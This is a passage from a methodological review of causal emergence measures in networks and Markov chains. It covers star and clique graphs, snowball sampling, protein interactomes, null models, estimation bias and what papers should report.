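The right-hand side is how far the graph's EI falls below its maximum. Merging nodes removes some of the overlap at the hub, but it also lowers the maximum because the graph has one fewer node. When α is below 1, hubs stay small and few mergers pass this test. One hub receives nearly all the walkers when α is high.

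### Stars and cliques

At very high α, the graph becomes a star, with links only between one hub and its N − 1 leaves. The next position shows only whether the walker was on the hub, so EI is h(1/N), the same rule as for the eight-state chain. Grouping the leaves raises EI to 1 bit for every N, as it did with eight nodes.

Two separate cliques give a similar result. In a clique, every node links to every other, and we can suppose that each node also links to itself. If the cliques have a and b nodes, a walker in the first moves to each of its a nodes with probability 1/a. The average of the rows is spread evenly over all a + b nodes, so

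EI = log₂(a + b) − (a log₂ a + b log₂ b)/(a + b) = h(a/(a + b))

The result is also h(a/(a + b)) if each node links to every node in the other group and to none in its own. A star is the case where a = 1. In all these graphs, the two-node description has an EI of 1 bit.

| Graph of 100 nodes | Micro EI | Macro EI | Gain in EI | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliques of 50 and 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
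| Cliques of 75 and 25 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| Cliques of 90 and 10 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Star | 0.08 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The gain in EI depends only on how unequal the groups are. As in the eight-state chain, it comes from the change in weights and disappears if each macro-node keeps the combined weight of its micro-nodes. It would also disappear in the star if the analyst weighted each node by how often a walker visits it. A walker spends half its time on the hub, so EI would be 1 bit at both scales.

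The pattern matches the results of a simulation in which Klein and Hoel divided 100 nodes into two clusters and varied the clusters' sizes and the share of links inside them. They made each cluster a macro-node without searching for other groupings. Emergence appeared when nearly all the links ran inside the clusters or nearly all ran between them, and it was most likely when the clusters differed in size. In most other settings, this grouping lowered EI.

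They conclude that finding macro-nodes differs from ordinary community detection, which looks for densely linked groups of any size. That difference depends on the score used. For example, two equal cliques have clear community structure, and their CP rises from 0.15 to 1 when each clique becomes a macro-node.

The star also helps explain why emergence peaks at moderate values of α. Its macro graph has only two nodes, so the gain cannot exceed 1 bit. A graph with a large hub and some structure elsewhere can gain more. For example, a 97-node graph made of a hub, its 90 leaves and a tail of six nodes in a line has an EI of 0.48 bits. Grouping only the leaves reduces the graph to eight nodes and raises EI to 2.27 bits, a gain of 1.79. This gain also comes entirely from the weights, because grouping cuts the leaves' combined weight from 0.93 to 0.125.

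Griebenow and colleagues list other improvements at the macroscale, including greater global efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the average shortest path between nodes. Part of this increase follows automatically from having fewer nodes. In a large star, most pairs of nodes are two steps apart, so efficiency is about 0.5. Grouping the leaves into one node raises it to 1 without making a walker move any faster.

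### Samples from real networks

Klein and Hoel took their 84 real networks mainly from Konect, a public database, using every available network with fewer than 40,000 nodes in the domains they chose. They sorted the networks into biological, social, informational and technological groups. Effectiveness, the older name for CP, was on average lowest in the biological networks and highest in the technological ones.

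Density could explain much of this difference. If every node has k links and walkers spread evenly, CP is 1 − log₂ k / log₂ N. For 500 nodes, that is 0.82 with three links per node and 0.45 with 30. Klein and Hoel also suggest that engineers tend to build sparser networks. They treat low effectiveness as a sign of room for emergence, but a random graph of 500 nodes with 30 links per node has plenty of room by that measure and should still show almost no emergence.

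Searching whole networks of this size was impractical, so the search used samples from the biological and technological networks. Each was a snowball sample, a connected part of the network grown outward from a random node. Each network provided 20 samples at each of four sizes (50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes). Biological samples showed significantly more emergence than technological ones, and the difference was clearer in larger samples.

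These results describe neighbourhoods, which can differ greatly from the networks around them. For example, by the earlier result, a random graph of 30,000 nodes with an average of 60 links each should show almost no emergence. But a 50-node sample that takes a node's neighbours before going any farther will usually consist of that node and 49 of its neighbours, with only about two links among the 49. This sample is almost a star, and a true 50-node star has a gain of 0.86 bits.

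The sampling could therefore make densely linked networks look more emergent than sparse ones. A sample from a road network, where most nodes have only a few links, has to extend several steps from its starting point. Nobody has shown that this sampling effect explains the biological result, but it would produce a difference in the same direction.

Klein and Hoel compared the groups with t-tests, which would overstate the evidence if they counted 20 samples from one network as 20 independent observations. More than half of the biological networks are maps of animal brains, and nine of the technological networks are power grids. Small networks also drop out as the sample size grows. The network of the 48 contiguous US states and Washington, D.C. has only 49 nodes, too few for even the smallest sample. Part of any change with sample size could therefore come from differences in which networks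 are included.

A null model would help distinguish between these explanations. Klein and Hoel expected that a configuration model, which reshuffles the links while keeping each node's number of links, would show negligible emergence. They don't report running one on the real networks in either the article or its supplement. Their expectation is also doubtful for graphs with a dominant hub. With single links, a star is the only graph in which one node has N − 1 links and every other node has one, so reshuffling it this way would preserve all of its emergence.

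*Emergence of informative higher scales in biological systems* reports gains in EI for two gene regulatory networks, one involved in mammalian heart development and the other from yeast. The second is the largest connected part of the yeast network, so the analysis didn't rely on small samples. But two examples can't show how common such gains are.

### Protein interactions in 1,840 species

Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution and emergence*, analysed a much larger collection, made up of interactomes from 1,539 bacteria, 111 archaea and 190 eukaryotes, with 8,782,166 interactions in total. An interactome is a network in which each node is a protein and each link is a recorded interaction, such as binding. The data came from *Evolution of resilience in protein interactomes across the tree of life* (Zitnik, Sosič and colleagues, 2019).

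Each whole interactome was searched with the spectral method, and macro-nodes were built with stationary weights. The main statistics include only species whose interactomes were based on more than 1,000 citations. Average effectiveness was 0.77 in bacteria and 0.72 in eukaryotes. Eukaryotes gained more EI from grouping, even after the gain was divided by log₂ of the number of proteins.

Klein and colleagues used each species' number of nucleotide substitutions to measure its genetic change since the root of the tree of life. This number had a correlation of 0.457 with the normalised gain, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. They interpret the trend as evidence that evolution favours noisy connections between individual proteins and more reliable connections between groups.

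Three controls make this study stronger than the work on snowball samples.

| Control | What Klein and colleagues changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | From 1% to 100% of the links, at random | Emergence fell as more links changed, in a similar way in all three domains of life |
| Soft configuration model | The arrangement of links, keeping the distribution of links per node; ten versions of each interactome | The average was at most 3% of the original emergence |
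| Reweighting | How evenly each protein divides its probability among its partners, in 50 bacteria and 50 eukaryotes | Bacteria and eukaryotes responded similarly |

The second control is the most informative because it shows that the number of partners per protein isn't enough to produce the emergence, which must depend on which proteins share partners. This differs from the star, where the number of links determines the emergence. Since so little emergence remains in the reshuffled networks, differences in density can't easily account for the gap between bacteria and eukaryotes.

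Rewiring is less useful for judging errors in the data because it simulates random mistakes, while laboratory errors can follow a pattern. If researchers tested one protein against hundreds of others but not those others against each other, they would record a hub with many leaves. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that some interactions are hard to detect and that this could bias the results.

The paper has no data on how often proteins bind, so its walker model also assumes that each of a protein's k partners has a probability of 1/k. The paper notes that the true probabilities depend on conditions such as each protein's abundance. The reweighting test varies these probabilities at random, without linking them to a protein's abundance or number of partners.

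To test whether the groups benefit the cell, they also removed increasing numbers of proteins at random and measured how far the interactome broke apart. On their resilience scale, proteins inside macro-nodes scored 0.543 and ungrouped proteins scored 0.331. This difference may partly reflect which nodes the search tends to group. In a star, the leaves form the macro-node and the hub stays outside it. Removing the hub disconnects every node, whereas removing a leaf leaves the rest connected. A star that had never evolved would therefore show the same difference, so the result is weak evidence that evolution favoured macroscales for their resilience.

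### Contributions from every scale

Jansma and Hoel returned to preferential attachment with the second version of the theory. For each value of α, they grew five graphs of 40 nodes, again with one link per new node, but treated each node as a state of a Markov chain. They used their branching search to estimate how much each scale contributes to CP.

For α below 1, the contributions were concentrated near the microscale. As α rose from 1 to 1.5, they moved towards the coarsest levels. Two 40-node trees with links in both directions, a line (which has no hub) and a star, show why. Any tree can be divided into two groups so that every link joins one group to the other. A walker then always alternates between the groups, so CP is 1 for this partition.

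| Tree of 40 nodes | Micro EI | Micro CP | EI with two groups | CP with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 4.35 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Star | 0.17 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |

In the line, the microscale accounts for 0.82 of the final CP, leaving 0.18 for all the coarser scales together. In the star, the microscale contributes 0.03. CP rises slowly and then quickly as the leaves merge, with the last three mergers contributing 0.69. The star's figures are exact, so the general shift towards the coarsest scales is unlikely to come only from sampling the partitions.

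The table also shows where the two versions of the theory disagree. Grouping the line into two loses 3.35 bits of EI, so this partition shows no emergence under the first version. Under the second it does, because CP rises by 0.18. The versions disagree in the same way for any tree with more than 1 bit of micro EI and a micro CP below 1, whatever the value of α. "No emergence below 1" is therefore a finding about EI. The equivalent finding under CP is that most of the contribution comes from the microscale.

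Both versions show a change near α = 1 and a strong coarse description for graphs dominated by one hub. These results hold across two scores and several searches, but the evidence isn't fully independent, because Hoel co-wrote all the graph studies and both versions were tested on graphs with one link per new node. With more links per new node, the graphs would contain loops and usually couldn't be divided perfectly into two alternating groups.

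The two studies also interpret α = 1 differently. Graphs grown at this value are called "scale-free" because the number of links per node follows a power law. Klein and Hoel treat it as the last point before higher scales appear, while Jansma and Hoel find that the hierarchy of scales is most complex near it. They calculate complexity by multiplying a measure of how evenly the contributions spread across levels by a measure of how much partitions within a level differ.

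These claims are compatible, because a graph can have many small contributions at different levels without any partition having a higher EI than the microscale. But when modeling such a network, an analyst using EI would keep every node, while one using CP would look at several scales.

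## Testing whether a finding survives other choices

An analyst can usually defend more than one choice of units, partition, search method and weights. If they publish the result of only one combination, readers can't tell what the others would show. The analyst can instead compute and publish the results of every defensible combination, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis.

### Running the alternatives

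1. Fix the micro-units, the time step and the kinds of macro description before computing any score, and write down the reasons.
2. List the other choices that a colleague could defend without having seen the results.
3. For every combination of choices, compute the micro score, the best macro score and the partition that gives it.
4. Report the smallest, median and largest gain, and the share of combinations that show a gain at all.
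5. Run the same calculation on null models, which are randomised versions of the system or the data.

The order matters because there are so many choices that an analyst could report emergence in many systems by changing the units until it appears. Klein and Hoel, whose two-cluster groupings mostly lowered EI, conclude that researchers should generally be "biased toward reduction". The list in step 2 should include at least one other set of units, because emergence can appear under one set and disappear under another.

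Klein and colleagues reran their comparison of protein networks on different sets of species. The correlation between genetic change and causal emergence had the same direction and was significant whether they used all the species, those with more than 1,000 citations, or only the 100 most cited. But related species aren't independent observations, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence.

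The original Ψ can be unstable across runs. In Sas and colleagues' simulated flocks without the avoidance rule, it averaged −1.39 with a standard deviation of 1.65, so some single runs could easily have been positive. The first-order correction cuts the standard deviation to 0.21, but reporting only this correction would have hidden the change in ranking that the full correction produces.

They also measured downward causation, in which a macro-variable predicts the future of a single part in a way that no separate part can. For the fish, this measure was −1.28 before the correction and −1.10 after it. It stayed negative, but only a positive value is conclusive on this test, so the result gives little support to their suggestion that the schools have no downward causation.

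Once the alternatives are in, the pattern matters more than any single number.

| Result across the alternatives | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Nearly all show a gain with the same blocks, and the null models show none | The grouping reflects the system's dynamics, at least for the units tried |
| Nearly all show a gain, but the blocks change | A simpler description exists, but no particular blocks have a claim to be natural |
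| Only one score or one set of weights shows a gain | The finding is about that measure |
| The null models gain as much as the system | The properties that the null models preserve are enough to explain the gain |
| Repeated runs of the same choices disagree | There is too little data, or the search is unreliable |

Telling the first two rows apart requires a way to compare partitions. One option is to count the pairs of states on which two partitions agree, meaning that both group the pair together or both separate it. With eight states, the partitions {1–7}, {8} and {1–6}, {7}, {8} agree on 22 of the 28 pairs, while {1–7}, {8} and {1–4}, {5–8} agree on 13. Unrelated partitions also agree on many pairs by chance, so the count must be compared with a baseline from random partitions.

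### Random partitions and rewired graphs

A null model keeps some properties of the system and randomises the rest. The properties it keeps determine which explanation the test can rule out.

Comparing a partition with random ones that have the same block sizes controls for the number and sizes of the blocks, which set the divisor in CP and the weights in EI. In the original eight-state chain, the partition {1–6}, {7}, {8} has an EI of 0.918 bits. Of the 28 partitions with blocks of six, one and one, the seven that keep state 8 alone all have this EI, and the other 21 have about 0.002 bits. A quarter of the partitions therefore do as well as this one, so there is nothing special about separating state 7 from states 1–6.

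Jansma and Hoel write that a randomly chosen scale is "often junk". Scoring all 90 ways to partition their six-state chain into three blocks would show whether the pairs' CP of 0.84 is unusually high and whether the generic grouping's 0.13 is typical.

Comparing a grouping with random partitions is a suitable test when the grouping was proposed beforehand, as with known brain regions. A grouping found by a search passes this test too easily, because the best of many partitions will beat most random ones even in pure noise. The fair comparison in that case is to randomise the system and repeat the whole search on each randomised version.

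The usual test for graphs is degree-preserving rewiring. The analyst picks two links, A–B and C–D, replaces them with A–D and C–B, and repeats this many times. Every node keeps its number of links but its neighbors change, so the test controls for hubs and density. Klein and colleagues rewired their protein networks using a version that preserves each node's number of links only on average, and almost none of the causal emergence remained.

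For a network of two separate triangles, the result of a rewiring test depends on whether the analyst records the rise in CP or the grouping that produces it. Of the 70 graphs in which six labelled nodes have two links each, 10 are pairs of triangles and 60 are hexagons, so rewiring that leaves every node with two links usually produces a hexagon. The micro CP is 0.613 in both kinds of graph. Grouping each triangle into a block raises CP to 1, because a walker never leaves its triangle. Grouping alternate nodes of the hexagon also raises CP to 1, because a walker changes groups at every step.

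The gain is 0.387 either way, so under this test the number of links per node would explain its size. But the blocks behave in opposite ways. An analyst could correctly claim that the triangles are separate communities, but not that they are unusually emergent.

The number of randomised copies also limits the conclusion. If the real network scores higher than all ten copies, counting shows at best that this would happen by chance one time in 11. Klein and colleagues used ten copies of each interactome, which is enough to detect an average drop of 97% across many species but would be few for judging a small difference in a single species.

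### Shuffled time series

With recorded data, the analyst can randomise the order of events in two common ways, which control for different things.

Shuffling whole time steps keeps the relations among the units at each moment but destroys the connection between one moment and the next. Any emergence that remains comes from the estimation method. The other method is to shift each unit's recording by a different amount, moving the end around to the beginning. This keeps each unit's pattern over time but removes the coordination between units. The analyst then recomputes the macro-variable from the shifted recordings.

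Ψ can be higher for unrelated units than for units linked by parity. In the original parity example by Rosas and colleagues, parity carries over with a fixed probability rather than always. With two bits and a probability of 0.9, Ψ is 0.53 bits. Now suppose the system is ten independent units and the macro-variable is their average. Each unit's activity is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a step later. The average carries 1.20 bits about its own future, and each unit carries 0.06 bits about that future. Subtracting the ten units' total from the average's 1.20 bits gives a Ψ of about 0.59 bits.

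| System | Ψ in the recording | Whole time steps shuffled | Each unit shifted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of ten unconnected units | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |

These are the values for very long recordings. The unconnected units have the larger Ψ, which is valid under the theory because no single unit determines the average, but it isn't evidence that the units cooperate. Shifting each unit separately would reveal this, but shuffling whole time steps would not.

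Sas and colleagues compare flocks that follow different rules but report no shuffled control in their main text. Their macro-variable, the centre of mass, is also an average. Shifting each animal's track separately in time would show how much of the Ψ of 0.98 for fish comes from swimming together and how much from each fish moving smoothly.

Shuffling whole time steps also makes chance variation look smaller than it is, because it removes the resemblance between successive frames of a recording, which shifting preserves. This resemblance means that 10,000 frames contain less information than 10,000 independent samples.

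### Untrained copies of a neural network

An untrained copy has the same layers and connections as a trained network, but random weights. Running the same inputs through both, with the same units and bins, controls for the architecture and the method of measurement. This test is especially useful when a score has a simple ceiling, as with the lists of countries Chen and colleagues used. If the untrained copy also reached the ceiling, the score could not be evidence of understanding.

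Training also makes some weights larger. The EI of a single connection depends on its weight, so a difference between trained and untrained networks may come from the size of the weights rather than from what the network learned. Another control is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement.

In studies of trained networks, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the early training stages of Pythia-1B for comparison, and Rajpal and Goodman used networks trained on scrambled targets. The scrambled targets are the more specific control because those networks also went through training, so comparing against them separates the effects of learning something from the effects of adjusting weights.

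The same idea could test the stronger claim by Yuan and colleagues that changes in EI during training can show how well a network will generalise. A network trained on randomly assigned labels can memorise its examples but can't generalise. If its EI followed the same curve as that of a network that does generalise, the claim would fail.

### Errors from estimating the probabilities

With real data, the analyst has to estimate transition probabilities from counts. Putting these estimates straight into the formula gives the plug-in estimate, which is usually too high.

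Suppose each of eight states leads to any of the eight with equal probability. All the rows are identical, so the true EI is 0. But 100 samples from each state will never divide perfectly evenly, so the estimated rows will differ and the formula will treat the differences as information. For two independent variables with n states each and N samples in total, the average excess is approximately

excess = (n − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

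For eight states and 800 samples, the excess is 0.044 bits. It grows with the number of cells in the table, so it is much larger at the microscale than for a partition into two blocks (about 0.001 bits if the blocks are equal), and too little data therefore hides causal emergence.

The eight-state chain has a slightly smaller excess because some transitions never occur. We can calculate the average estimate exactly if we assume that the analyst sets the system to each state equally often. The macro EI for {1–7}, {8} is 1 bit for any number of samples, because each block leads only to itself.

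| Samples per state | Average estimate of micro EI | Macro EI | Apparent gain in EI | Apparent gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.31 | 1 | −0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Exact TPM | 0.54 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

With five samples per state, an analyst would on average conclude that grouping reduces EI. With ten samples, the estimate would still miss nearly all of the real gain. CP is less sensitive in this example because the microscale excess is divided by 3.

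The problem quickly becomes unmanageable for joint states of many units. Ten on/off units have 1,024 joint states, and with 10,000 samples the formula gives an excess of 75 bits. EI can't exceed 10 bits here, so the approximation is invalid at this sample size and the estimate is unreliable. Even a million samples would leave an excess of about 0.75 bits.

Ψ avoids the joint table, which is one reason Rosas and colleagues recommend it for large systems, but its many small errors add up. With eight bins per variable and 10,000 independent samples, each mutual information estimate is about 0.0035 bits too high. Ψ subtracts one such estimate for each unit, so it is about 0.03 bits too low for ten units and 1.8 bits too low for 500. These figures apply when the units actually carry no information about the macro-variable. The first-order correction partly offsets this error because it multiplies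 another estimated quantity by the number of units minus one.

### Errors from choosing the best partition

The search introduces an error in the opposite direction. In the eight-state system of pure noise, eight partitions separate one state from the other seven. Each has a true EI of 0 and, with 800 samples, an average estimate of about 0.002 bits. But an analyst who picks the highest of the eight estimates will get about 0.007 bits on average. A search of all 4,140 partitions has many more chances to find one with a high estimate due to sampling noise.

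In this example, the best of the eight partitions is still far below the microscale's 0.044 bits, so the net error favours the microscale. A common correction subtracts the average excess at each level. The micro EI is then 0 on average, which is correct, but the chosen partition keeps about 0.005 bits that are due entirely to chance. Because the correction removes one bias and leaves the other, it can create a small, spurious case of causal emergence.

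The net direction depends on the number of states, the amount of data, the score and the search, so no general formula can predict it and the analyst has to simulate. One simulation should use a system without emergence, with as many states and samples as the real data, to show how often the method finds a false gain.

Another simulation should use a system with built-in emergence, such as the cycles of Jansma and Hoel. In their seven-state versions, only one of the 877 possible partitions contributes any gain in CP above the microscale. If a method can't find that partition in simulated data of realistic length, its negative results deserve little trust. Jansma and Hoel's method lists every partition whose ΔCP exceeds a small threshold. When the probabilities are estimated, that threshold should come from the simulations, because chance alone will make many contributions slightly positive.

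### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

Splitting the data removes the advantage of picking the luckiest partition.

1. Divide the data into two halves. For a time series, use two continuous stretches with a gap between them, because neighbouring moments are too similar to count as separate evidence.
2. Run the whole search on the first half, including any choice of thresholds or number of blocks.
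3. Compute the scores of the microscale and the chosen partition on the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and check whether both searches choose the same blocks.

In the noise example, each half has 400 samples. The best of the eight partitions scores about 0.014 bits on the half used to select it and 0.004 on the other half, the same as a randomly chosen partition.

But halving the data also doubles the plug-in excess. The micro EI is now about 0.088 bits too high in each half, so split-sample scoring on its own makes a real gain harder to detect. An analyst can bracket the true value with a second calculation that estimates the probabilities on the first half and measures how well they predict the transitions in the second. Random errors in the estimated probabilities make these predictions worse, so the result is too low by about the same amount. For the noise system, it averages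 roughly −0.088, while the plug-in estimate averages 0.088. The true value, 0, lies between them. (The analyst should add a small count to every cell first, because a transition that never occurred in the first half would otherwise have a probability of 0 and an infinite penalty.)

If the macroscale does better than the microscale on both estimates, the gain is unlikely to come from the amount of data. If it does better on only one, there isn't enough data to tell.

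### The eight-state chain under test

For the original chain, we know the TPM, so only the analyst's choices need testing. The partition {1–7}, {8} does much better than random partitions with the same block sizes. There are eight partitions with blocks of seven and one. This one scores 1 bit and the other seven score 0.0007, so the gain depends on separating state 8 in particular. With only eight partitions to compare, a significance test could never give a probability below one in eight, but the gap is large enough to make the test unnecessary. The partition also passes the consistency tests. The length of the time step makes no difference, because the chain has the same transition probabilities over any number of steps.

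The micro-units can change without affecting what the two blocks do. A cruder instrument might record states 1 to 7 as four groups, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7}, or a finer one might show that state 8 is really seven states that move at random among themselves. The table gives the gain from moving to the two blocks for each microscale, with equal weights on the blocks and with weights inherited from the microscale.

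| Microscale | EI gain, equal weights | EI gain, inherited weights | CP gain, equal weights | CP gain, inherited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight states | 0.456 | 0 | 0.819 | 0.362 |
| States 1–7 recorded as four groups | 0.278 | 0 | 0.689 | 0.411 |
| State 8 recorded as seven states | 0 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.737 |

EI rises in two of the six combinations, while CP rises in all six, by between 0.362 and 0.819. The claim that the two blocks are a good division of this system holds up well, but the claim that they have more effective information than the microscale holds only with equal weights and a microscale in which the blocks differ in size.

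The share of successes also depends on which cases the analyst includes. If we varied one choice at a time, starting from the original eight states with equal weights, EI would rise in two of four cases. Adding ten longer time steps, none of which changes the result, would make it 12 of 14. Computing every combination avoids this, because the longer time steps would then add failures as well as successes and leave the share at one third. Adding more ways of lumping states 1 to 7 would still raise the share, though never above half, because EI can't rise under inherited weights. Readers should therefore see the results for each decision separately as well as the overall share.

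Adding more measures of causation can pad the list too, since those that Comolatti and Hoel compared share the same ingredients.

### What a paper should report

- The micro-units and their possible states, the time step, and the reasons for choosing them, with a note of which choices came before the results.
- The kinds of macro description that the search allowed, and whether it required dynamical consistency.
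- The score, the intervention weights at each level, and EI in bits alongside any gain in CP.
- The search method, its settings and the number of partitions it tried, with the results of repeated runs.
- The chosen partition itself, and how often the alternatives produced the same blocks.
- The gain under every alternative, including those that showed a loss.
- The result of the same search on a null model, with a statement of what that model preserves.
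- For estimated probabilities, the number of samples per state and the scores on data that played no part in choosing the partition.
- The TPM or the data, and the code.
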